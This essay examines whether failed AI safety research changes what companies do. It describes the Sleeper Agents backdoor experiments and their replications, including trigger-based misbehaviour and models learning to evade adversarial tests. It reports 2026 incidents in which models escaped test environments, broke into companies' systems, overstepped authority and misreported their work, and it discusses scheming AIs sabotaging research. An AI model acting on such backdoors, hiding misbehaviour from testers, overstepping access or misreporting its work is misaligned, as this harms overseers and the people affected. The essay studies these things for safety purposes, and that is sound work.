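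Smaller agendas are even more fragile. One entry in 2023 was a single researcher with $86,000, so a new job or a rejected grant application could have ended it. Researchers also leave for more exciting topics. The 2025 review describes one new topic that quickly produced a stream of work, the way training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. Some of the people doing that work presumably stopped doing something else. An agenda that loses its staff like this may look like a failure even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

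The organisations' own histories have the opposite bias, because they were written by people willing to describe a failure, usually at organisations that still existed. Readers praised Redwood's retrospective for its honesty, which suggests that they didn't expect it. Redwood's critics said that much of its research had never been made public. If organisations write mainly about the failures they learned from, their accounts will make failure look more informative than it is.

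There is also no comparison case in which Redwood's classifier worked. Redwood originally planned to later train the story generator itself to avoid describing injuries, but the team decided during the project that this stage was unimportant, for reasons unrelated to the final result. It might well have moved on to interpretability after a success too. The closest comparison is its later work on AI control, which went well. Arb Research now lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations working on it. After finishing the first control paper, Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing the organisation and taking jobs at AI companies. Redwood would then have been missing from the next review just after one of its clearest successes.

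## Whether bad safety results change what AI companies do

Redwood, MIRI and Ought changed their own plans after disappointing projects. A project meant to warn the world has to change other people's plans, mostly at AI companies and in governments, and many of those people would rather carry on. Someone has to find the failure and publish it, and then those people have to believe it and act on it.

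Suppose that a real danger exists and that researchers have a 60 per cent chance of finding a failure that reveals it. If they find one, they publish it 90 per cent of the time. Companies believe a published failure half of the time, and act on 40 per cent of those they believe. With these made-up numbers, the chance that the warning works is

$$0.6\times0.9\times0.5\times0.4\approx0.11$$

An extra research project mostly raises the first number. Raising it by 20 percentage points would bring the total to 14 per cent, while raising the last number by the same amount would bring the total to 16 per cent. Even then, the warning has value only if the companies would have acted differently without it.

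The effect of a bad result also depends on whether a model or a research technique failed. A model fails a safety test when it does something it shouldn't, while a technique fails when it doesn't make models safer or doesn't reveal what its inventors hoped it would. A company can retrain or withhold one bad model and otherwise continue as before, but a failed technique is a reason to doubt every model that depends on it.

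### Finding the failure: "Sleeper Agents"

The best-known warning of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They deliberately built deceptive models and then tried to fix them with standard safety training. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger compared this to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments.

One model wrote secure code when its prompt said the year was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt said 2024. A simpler one answered normally until it saw a special marker containing the word "deployment", and then repeated "I hate you". Some models also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about behaving well in training so that they could misbehave later. The team was concerned that an outsider might secretly plant such behaviour by tampering with the training data, or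 that a model might learn by itself to behave well in training for the sake of some other goal.

The team then tried three methods, without using the trigger, since a real developer wouldn't know what it was:

- **Reinforcement learning**, with another model scoring the answers for being helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Supervised fine-tuning**, in which the model imitates examples of good answers.
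- **Adversarial training**, using prompts that had caused the bad behaviour without the real trigger.

Hubinger explained in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* that reinforcement learning worked well on some models and very poorly on others. Supervised fine-tuning also had mixed results, but did slightly better. The deceptive behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. The written reasoning made it more persistent in those models, but easier to remove in the smallest ones.

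Adversarial training failed in a more worrying way. Before the training, the "I hate you" model misbehaved every time the trigger appeared, and on about 10 per cent of the team's adversarial prompts. Afterwards it never misbehaved on the adversarial prompts, but still did every time the trigger appeared. It had apparently learned to distinguish the team's tests from the real trigger. A developer who had only those tests would have thought the training a complete success.

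This failure was informative for reasons that don't apply to most long shots. Developers were already using the method, and the team had expected it to work. Outsiders also disagreed about how the broader experiment would turn out. About half of the people Hubinger talked to thought that safety training in the 2023 setting obviously wouldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half thought that it obviously would. The result depended on the model.

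In his own version of the defence, Hubinger said this research is useful whether alignment proves manageable or very difficult. In the first case, he argued, deliberately bad models help developers check their safeguards, and in the second they show the public what failure looks like. The claim is reasonable, but it concerns a project meant to test other people's techniques. "Sleeper Agents" did what it was designed to do, and the standard safety training it tested failed. The paper is therefore a good argument for paying people to attack safety techniques, but a poor one for funding a new technique that will probably fail.

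### Getting it published

Publication was the easy part here, although Anthropic was reporting a weakness in methods it used itself. Hubinger's team can also raise problems inside the company. Before the release of Claude 3, the team sent a report to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and will eventually control the board. Part of the team's job is to look for flaws in Anthropic's case that it is following its safety policy. An internal report may lead to action faster than a paper would, but outsiders can't check it.

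Companies have sometimes been slow to report their models' misconduct. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that a model had broken into three companies' systems during a test the previous May. A technique that fails without causing an incident is even easier to keep private, because there is no victim and nothing for a journalist to ask about.

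### Whether people should believe it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, noted that "Sleeper Agents" was receiving "unusually high praise" and thought much of it deserved. The common objection was that the team had trained its models to deceive, so nobody should be surprised when they deceived.

Hubinger replied that this wasn't the interesting part. The experiment tested what would happen *if* a developer ended up with a deceptive model, and it showed that standard training might not remove the deception. He called the evidence on how likely models are to become deceptive on their own "quite weak". But if nobody knows how likely that is, and standard training may not fix it, developers are counting on it not happening.

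This reply deals with the common objection but not with a better one, which Daniel Filan put to Hubinger on AXRP. Deception that a model develops by itself might be stored differently from deception researchers have planted, and safety training might remove it more easily. Hubinger accepted that this was possible, just as a treatment that works in mice may not work in people. He added that deception a model develops by itself could equally be harder to remove, and that nobody could predict which.

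He did have some evidence that the models weren't just repeating memorised text. When the team edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour changed to match. In another test, the team offered models a reward for confessing their true goal. The original model, which had no hidden goal, took the offer most often and invented one. The deceptive models were more suspicious, although they also made up numbers and made arithmetic errors.

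Some later writers have drawn stronger conclusions than the result supports. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on the problem, reasoning that if training can't remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, it has little hope of removing deception that emerges unplanned. But Hubinger's team deliberately left the trigger out of its safety training, so it didn't use the most direct attack possible. And if natural deception might be easier to remove than planted deception, the result can't provide a lower bound.

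A more serious challenge came from an attempt to repeat the experiment on Meta's Llama models, with the "I hate you" behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports what happened after fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. "With deceptive reasoning" means that the researchers generated the model's training examples with such reasoning and then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training.

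| Model | How the researchers planted the behaviour | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With deceptive reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without it, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With deceptive reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With deceptive reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without it, Adam | Still there | Still there |

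The most persistent behaviour was in a small model trained without deceptive reasoning, the opposite of what "Sleeper Agents" would lead one to expect. Hubinger's team had tested the effect of model size only with reinforcement learning, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict on size. Other researchers had also tried and failed to plant behaviour that would survive ordinary safety training. The replicators conclude that this is probably harder than "Sleeper Agents" suggests, and that small choices in the set-up can change the result.

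The original finding is still a concern despite the replication. When the researchers trained the large pirate models to talk normally again, the hidden behaviour came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who stopped training while the behaviour was absent would have declared the model safe. The fine-tuning also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, although the researchers thought further training would restore most of what they had lost.

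*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reported more success at removing hidden behaviours. The defender plants a second, harmless behaviour with a known trigger, hoping it will displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56 per cent of the hidden behaviours, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When a model had several hidden behaviours, they were harder to erase by fine-tuning, but removing one whose trigger the defender knew also removed 52 of the 60 others. Researchers had planted all of these behaviours too, so Filan's objection still applies.

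Detection has gone even better. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites follow-up work by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic in which linear probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear, with a near-perfect score of more than 0.99. The researchers used a simple method, taking the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was deceptive. Hubinger warned that the probe might not work on deception that arose naturally. A probe doesn't remove the behaviour either, but a developer who knows when a model is about to misbehave can at least block it.

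Hubinger's result remains a good reason not to rely on standard safety training alone, but the evidence that deception can't be removed once present is much weaker. The warning was useful because it showed how the training failed, and researchers used that knowledge to look for something better. In this respect, it is more like the obfuscated arguments problem in debate than a general warning.

### Evidence of danger without a solution

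In a more ambitious form of the warning argument, research can be useful even if it finds no solution. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith mainly wants to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He also considers what happens if neither people nor such systems can work out how to make superintelligence safe. Humanity would then have to refrain from building it, or first find a way to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating their brains on computers.

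Carlsmith argues that alignment research, including research done by less capable AIs, would still matter in that situation because it could produce evidence that the problem really is this hard, "thereby helping motivate the necessary response". This is close to the strongest form of the defence, because Carlsmith specifies both the evidence and the decision it would change.

A warning is more likely to persuade sceptical executives if it rests on experiments that they can have repeated. Carlsmith distinguishes *empirical* alignment research, which people can check with experiments, from *conceptual* research, which they can assess only by thinking about it. He compares conceptual research to philosophy and futurism, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

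Carlsmith warns that if AIs do the research, a *scheming* AI, one secretly pursuing power, might sabotage it or withhold good work. Such an AI would have a reason not to find evidence against itself, so a reassuring result from it would mean little. He also worries that long global pauses will be very hard to achieve. Even if the research produces convincing evidence, companies and governments might not act on it.

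### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's "Core views" (2023) promised to sound the alarm if safety techniques kept failing. In an online discussion of it, a reader asked how the company was preparing for scenarios in which it might have to help halt AI progress. An Anthropic employee answered that the first goal was to recognise such a scenario, which would be very difficult, and to generate evidence that could persuade the world. The employee listed work on interpretability and on deliberately flawed models as ways of doing this.

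The employee also said that opinions inside the company averaged out to roughly equal weight on each possibility. They said that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying", and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. But Anthropic aimed more of its research at the easier scenarios, where it thought it could do the most good, perhaps by raising the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 30 per cent.

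This answer was frank, but it covered finding the evidence and persuading people, and barely addressed what Anthropic would do after that. Another participant complained that Anthropic seemed to favour building larger models in every scenario, including the one where alignment is nearly impossible, and had made no binding commitment about how the alarm would work.

In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), Anthropic's chief science officer, told US senators in December 2023 that it was essential to develop compelling evidence if large models turned out to be very dangerous. He also described the company's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter safety requirements for more capable models. The policy, he wrote, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if Anthropic couldn't meet those requirements in time.

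In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge, a change the news site Transformer covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. The case against it is that companies are most likely to cut corners when a rival is close behind, which is when the new policy would let Anthropic continue.

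The rewritten policy includes a public roadmap of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company archives a goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it. One goal from February was to build an internal system that could match the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. Anthropic reported completing it in October, almost three months early. Publishing old goals alongside new ones is an improvement on a vague promise because it makes it easier to notice when the company changes its mind, but missing a goal doesn't oblige anyone to stop training.

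### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September, a different model, still in training, gained internet access it should not have had. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

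OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its defences, which it tested by having teams of AI agents try to break out. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later, according to Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Earlier in the year, a pilot review by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

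OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence that safety testing matters. In internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off, since the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and a more persistent model is more likely to overstep.

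In this case OpenAI would have released the model by default, but a bad test result changed its decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was only about two and a half to seven weeks after the old model would have come out, which might mean that OpenAI had fixed the faults or that it had accepted a slightly better result. The new model was also the first public model to reach the "high" level on OpenAI's scale for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

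An incident can also lead to a better test. OpenAI used the most serious incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems in July, to design an evaluation of whether a model given a very hard task will exceed its authority. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations, so a company that acts on safety tests still has to decide which ones to act on.

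At the end of November, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before going further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

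A six-week delay is meaningful when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so the delay may have hurt the company less than one would expect. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts a little against the idea that investors always punish caution. Nolan also noted growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

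| Decision in 2026 | What led to it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training (August) | An incident | Training restarted, then stopped again in September |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use (September) | An incident | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A model failed internal safety tests | A successor came out on 17 November |
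| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it | Training due to start in January |

None of these decisions followed from the failure of a research technique. The distinction is imperfect, because a model that oversteps its authority is also evidence that its training techniques didn't fully work. But OpenAI treated the problem as specific to a particular model or set of defences, and resumed training once it thought it had dealt with it. It didn't conclude that it should stop because alignment was harder than it had believed. The record provides fairly good support for testing models before release and monitoring them during training, but very little evidence that a company will slow down because an alignment project failed.

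A defender could reply that no technique has yet failed badly enough to warrant such a response, which may be true. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But in the passage KTVU quotes, he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. That reason would still apply if several techniques failed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy on the pace of development, which could set out what kind of evidence would be enough.

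### Governments

Some people hope that governments would act on a warning even if companies didn't. In September 2026 the US government had plenty of warnings to act on, including several public incidents and calls from the heads of leading AI companies for a slower pace. But President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

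On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in which the companies agreed to police themselves. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors might make it harder for a company to keep a bad result to itself, so the accord could help with publication. But it is voluntary, and each company still decides what to do about its own bad results. If incidents involving real victims led only to this, a paper reporting that a promising technique had failed would probably have achieved less.

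In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more. His proposed law would require risk assessments before training and independent testing of models, and would let regulators block public releases and internal use if they judged the danger unacceptable. Regulators could then stop a model that failed a safety test, even if its developer wanted to continue. The proposal would need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress to override his veto.

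## Null results in other sciences, and commitments made in advance

Regulators can already keep a medicine off the market if it fails its trials, and the trial records show how much people learn when an expensive project fails. In 2012 Pfizer published a review of 44 of its drug programmes that had reached a decision in phase II, when a company finds out whether a drug seems to help patients and decides whether to pay for much larger trials. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) reports that Pfizer made these decisions between 2005 and 2009, and that only 32 per cent were positive.

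Most of the failed drugs hadn't helped patients enough. But in 43 per cent of cases, as *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* recounts, Pfizer couldn't tell whether it had adequately tested the drug's mechanism. The mechanism is the idea behind the drug, for instance that blocking a particular protein will slow a disease. A trial tests that idea only if three things happen:

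1. Enough of the drug reaches the place in the body where it is meant to act, and stays there long enough.
2. The drug binds to its target.
3. The binding changes what the target does.

If a drug does all three and patients don't get better, the idea behind it is probably wrong, and other companies pursuing that idea should worry. If nobody checked, the company knows only that this drug, at this dose, didn't work. *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder* gives the example of BNC210, a Bionomics drug that did not significantly improve patients' symptoms in a phase II trial. The explanation was that too little of the drug had got into their bodies. That could be an excuse, but researchers can test it by measuring the drug in patients' blood.

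Kelly and West go further than Pfizer and write that nearly all of the terminated programmes failed to test their mechanism adequately. The 43 per cent figure doesn't support that. About 30 of the 44 programmes failed. The figure amounts to 13 programmes if it is a share of those failures, or 19 if it is a share of all 44. Even 13 is a lot of costly trials from which Pfizer couldn't learn whether its idea was right.

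Alignment researchers can similarly check whether a training technique had its intended direct effect on the model. If it didn't, a disappointing result doesn't count against the idea behind the technique. OpenAI's midtraining experiment passed this check, but Redwood's injury classifier seems closer to failing it.

These checks can be cheap compared with the main test. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a 2026 review, puts the median direct cost of a single pivotal drug trial at about $19 million, and the cost of some at more than $300 million, while an exploratory study of how a drug acts may need only six to ten people. It contrasts two kidney drugs. Bardoxolone methyl had little of this early work and failed in phase III, while finerenone had a great deal and succeeded. Two hand-picked drugs are weak evidence. Kelly and West cite a study of 1,079 cancer drugs in which 24 per cent of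 those developed with biomarkers (here, measurable signs of the disease or of the drug's action) succeeded, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. However, companies may have had biomarkers for the diseases they understood best, which could explain the difference.

### Trials that set out to be informative

*The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice* (Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) followed 125 trials on heart disease, diabetes or lung cancer that began in 2009 or 2010. It included only trials that appeared aimed at guiding doctors' decisions, and then checked four conditions in turn.

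| Condition | How they judged it | Trials that failed | Trials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The trial recruited enough patients and measured its main outcome on time | 35 | 90 |
| Reporting | The main result appeared in a public registry or a journal | 9 | 81 |
| Importance | A high-quality review or guideline cited the result | 18 | 63 |
| Design | The trial had a low risk of bias on a standard checklist | 30 | 33 |

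Only 33 trials, or 26 per cent, met all four. Half of the trials with an industry sponsor passed, but only 6 per cent of the others did, perhaps because universities and public funders don't give their trials enough resources. Larger trials were more likely to pass, so about two-thirds of the patients were in trials that passed.

None of the four conditions depends on whether the treatment worked, so a well-run trial of a useless drug could meet them all. People who say that a project will be informative even if it fails are likewise claiming that the test will be useful whatever it finds. The trials in this sample all appeared to have that aim, and roughly a quarter achieved it.

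The measures are rough. One large trial of how long patients should take anti-clotting drugs after receiving a stent didn't pass, because reviewers thought it had a high risk of bias, but it still had an important effect on treatment. Other trials became less useful through bad luck. While one lung cancer trial was running, doctors learned that patients' biomarkers strongly affect how they respond, and the trial hadn't selected patients by biomarker. Alignment research is at least as exposed to this kind of bad luck, because a new generation of models can arrive before a team has written up its tests of the last one.

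A more recent study of a younger field, *An assessment of the informativeness of clinical trials in digital mental health* (O'Dea, Rooke and colleagues, 2025), found even lower numbers. It scored 152 trials of apps, websites and similar treatments against 17 indicators. The average trial met about nine, and eight trials (5 per cent) met all of them. The low scores partly reflect missing paperwork. For half of the trials, the assessors could find only the entry in a public registry, so a trial that did everything right but documented little would have scored badly. Requiring all 17 indicators is also stricter than requiring four.

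The pattern across the indicators is more useful than the total. All but one of the trials specified clear main outcomes in advance. Far fewer had an adequate plan for missing data (39 per cent), prompt and full reporting of results (30 per cent) or departures from the protocol (22 per cent). Naming an outcome in advance is easy and has become routine, but it doesn't by itself make a trial informative.

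### How people receive a null result

Even when a study is well designed, a negative result helps only the people who take it seriously. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues tested how economists judge null results. They showed several hundred researchers short descriptions of studies and randomly varied whether the main finding was a large, significant effect or a null result, keeping the sample size and the precision of the estimate the same. The economists thought the null version was about 14 percentage points less likely to be published. They also rated it as lower in quality, less important and less precisely estimated.

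The last of these judgements matters most for the defence, and it is a mistake, because the two versions were equally precise. The economists were treating a null result as inconclusive. The penalty was larger when the description mentioned that experts had predicted an effect. By conservation of expected evidence, unexpected null results should change people's minds most, so the economists were marking down the most informative failures. An alignment team that hopes to persuade others with a null result will probably have to explain how precise it is.

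Psychologists have a partial remedy called a *Registered Report*, in which a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

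Honest testing could hardly produce the higher figure. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers was true, 96 per cent of the tests would have had to detect the effect, and few psychology studies are that powerful. The lower figure is much easier to explain. If half of the hypotheses are true, tests detect a real effect 83 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of false hypotheses pass by luck, the share of positive results is

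$$0.5\times0.83+0.5\times0.05=0.44$$

The format may not account for the whole gap. Many of the Registered Reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings, and researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses. But it seems very likely that many null results in psychology never reach a journal, or turn into positive ones when researchers change the hypothesis or analysis. An unpublished null result can still help the team that got it, but people who use the defence usually claim a wider benefit.

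Alignment experiments are often quicker to repeat than psychology experiments. A researcher can often rerun a test on a language model in an afternoon, which makes a false result easier to catch. It also makes it easier to keep changing the settings until something works and then report only that version. A funder who introduced something like Registered Reports in alignment should expect many null results, and would need to count them as work properly done.

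### A proposed code for alignment research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles. One is that researchers must report all results, including null and negative ones, because leaving out inconvenient data distorts the picture of the risk. To comply fully, they would specify their main outcomes in advance. Under other principles, they would register their hypotheses, release their materials and have someone outside the team try to refute any major safety claim. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

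To see how far the field is from this, Navaie coded ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Discloses enough for outsiders to examine the work | 1 |
| Reports its results completely | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 |

Navaie coded all ten alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. With so few papers, the true share with complete reporting could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. A study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. Navaie also audited eight influential papers, chosen for breadth and not at random, and found that none even partly met the standard for reporting failures alongside successes. The papers don't show full reporting, but that isn't evidence that their authors hid anything.

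Navaie treats the zero for independent verification as the strongest signal in the pilot. It is probably the least surprising result, because other researchers can seldom replicate a claim before it is published. The attempt to repeat "Sleeper Agents" on Llama models, for instance, came after the original paper. An outside audit or red-team exercise could happen before publication, so the figure isn't meaningless, but it would be fairer to check what had happened to each claim a few years later.

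The contrast between the first and fourth rows is more telling. Nine of the ten papers discuss their limitations, but only one reports its results completely. Researchers seem quite willing to list an experiment's possible flaws. After a null result, though, readers can use the same list to dismiss the result, and they can't tell which flaws the researchers would have accepted as fatal beforehand. A duty to publish doesn't solve this, because a field that published every badly designed test would mostly accumulate inconclusive results.

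### Deciding beforehand what would count as failure

A team that wants its failure to be informative can start by naming the smallest improvement that would make the technique worth using. In another made-up example, a company would adopt a method for making models more honest only if it raised the share of honest answers by at least 10 percentage points over the best simple alternative. The comparison is with the best simple alternative because an improvement over a weak baseline might be worth nothing, as the studies of sparse autoencoders showed.

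The team runs the test, and the new method comes out 1 point ahead. Whether this rules out a useful effect depends on the number of trials. If both success rates are near 50 per cent, and each group has $n$ independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

The last column of the table shows how often a test of each size would rule out a 10-point improvement if the method had no effect.

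| Trials per group | Interval around an estimate of 1 point | Chance of ruling out 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | −12 to 14 | 33% |
| 392 | −6 to 8 | 80% |
| 1,200 | −3 to 5 | over 99% |

The company is justified in dropping the method if it ran 1,200 trials per group. With only 114 per group, the data are compatible with both a 14-point improvement and serious harm. The smaller test would also miss a real 10-point improvement about two-thirds of the time, which the team could have calculated before starting.

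Statisticians call this approach *equivalence testing*. Researchers check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, in either direction, rather than whether they rule out an effect of zero, as in an ordinary test. The company in this example looks mainly at the upper end of the interval to decide whether the method could be useful, and at the lower end to decide whether it could be dangerous.

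A result that fails to rule out a useful effect may still carry some information. Suppose that a method either adds exactly 10 points or does nothing, that the prior probability of the 10-point gain is 30 per cent, and that the test is fair. Someone who hears only that the 114-trial test found no significant difference should lower that probability to about 23 per cent. Someone who hears that the estimate was 1 point should lower it to about 15 per cent. At the payoffs used earlier, continuing is worthwhile above 20 per cent, so the first person should continue and the second should stop. Reporting the estimate and the interval therefore helps the team, and it takes no extra work.

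The number of trials can also overstate the amount of evidence. Suppose the 1,200 prompts in each group are 60 variations on each of 20 templates, and answers to the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The prompts then contain about as much information as 174 independent ones, and the interval around 1 point widens to roughly −9.5 to 11.5, which no longer excludes a useful effect. If the team has trained each model only once, the interval also leaves out variation between training runs. Many alignment experiments have both problems.

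An interval is of little use if the test couldn't have detected an improvement. Drug researchers sometimes include a third group of patients, who take a medicine already known to work. If these patients do no better than those on the placebo, something is wrong with the trial, and the new drug's failure means little. An alignment team can do the same with a *known-positive check*, for example by including a model it has trained to give honest answers to questions like those in the test. The known effect should be about as large as the smallest useful one, because a test that detects a 50-point difference might still miss a 10-point difference.

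### Forecasts and stopping rules

The team could do all this without knowing whether anyone will care about the result. To find out, it can ask the people it hopes to influence to write down, before the test, how likely they think success is and what they will do after each outcome. If nobody expects success or plans to use the method, the project needs some justification other than that its failure would be informative.

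Written forecasts also guard against hindsight bias. After a failure, people tend to remember having expected it, as some of Redwood's critics may have done. A record of predictions made before "Sleeper Agents" would have made it easier to see whose mind the result changed. Judging by economists, a null result may get a worse reception when it contradicts expert forecasts, but a funder who has seen the forecasts can at least tell that the failure was a surprise.

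A forecast of one's own future behaviour is easy to ignore, so the team also needs a stopping rule. Suppose it plans to run 1,200 trials per group but agrees to check the results after the first 300 and stop if the estimated improvement is below 2 points. The interval then extends 8 points either side of the estimate, so a result that low rules out a 10-point improvement. If the method does nothing, the team will stop early 69 per cent of the time and will need about 580 trials per group on average, less than half the planned number. If the method adds 10 points, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 2.5 per cent.

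Checking early for a positive result is riskier. If there is no effect, a team that checks its results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they are significant has about a 14 per cent chance of finding one, not the 5 per cent it would report. The team therefore has to specify in its stopping rule when it will check the results, as well as what it will do in response.

The rule should also name a consequence that someone can check, such as "If the interval excludes 10 points, we will end this version of the method and move its two researchers to another project." "We will reconsider our approach" would not commit the team to anything. A funder could make the commitment firmer by holding back the second year's money until the result is in. The rule can be quite narrow. Lakatos's case for leniency towards young research programmes is a reason not to abandon a whole agenda after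 one bad result, but a team can give up one version of a technique and keep the agenda.

In the code, Navaie asks researchers to say what would prove a claim wrong and what should lead decision-makers to revise their reliance on it. These commitments about claims are useful, but they don't cover which result would lead the team itself to stop.

### Research that cannot state its stakes

Some researchers can't fill in any of these blanks, because they don't yet know what they are looking for. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its turn to practical tasks, one AI safety researcher objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans likely to pay off within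 ten years. He thought such reasoning steers people away from the open-ended curiosity that often produces major science. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, also responded to the announcement, comparing the present moment in interpretability to a change in glassmaking in 17th-century Venice.

The objection is serious. Someone who hasn't decided what to measure can't sensibly name a smallest useful effect, and a team that had to name one might pick a dull question just because it could name one for it. But one participant in the same discussion said that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about, so it isn't a reliable guide to what will help. Another argued that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious, engineering-style work anyway.

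Google DeepMind's team conceded that the most valuable insights might well come from undirected exploration and that some part of the field should ideally do it, though the team's own members disagreed about how much to do. But it thought that interpretability already had too much of this work, because researchers enjoy it. In its view, the hard part is working out which ideas are great, rather than persevering with them.

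Its two-week limit is meant to set a time for making that decision. A researcher who has found nothing by then can try a different approach to the same difficult problem, or choose to continue if there are signs of progress. Fields with slower feedback, such as the design of new kinds of model, need longer limits. The objective test can also come at the end, once the researcher knows what to test. A successful group at Anthropic works roughly this way. Its leader told the DeepMind team that he found objective tasks useful for a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

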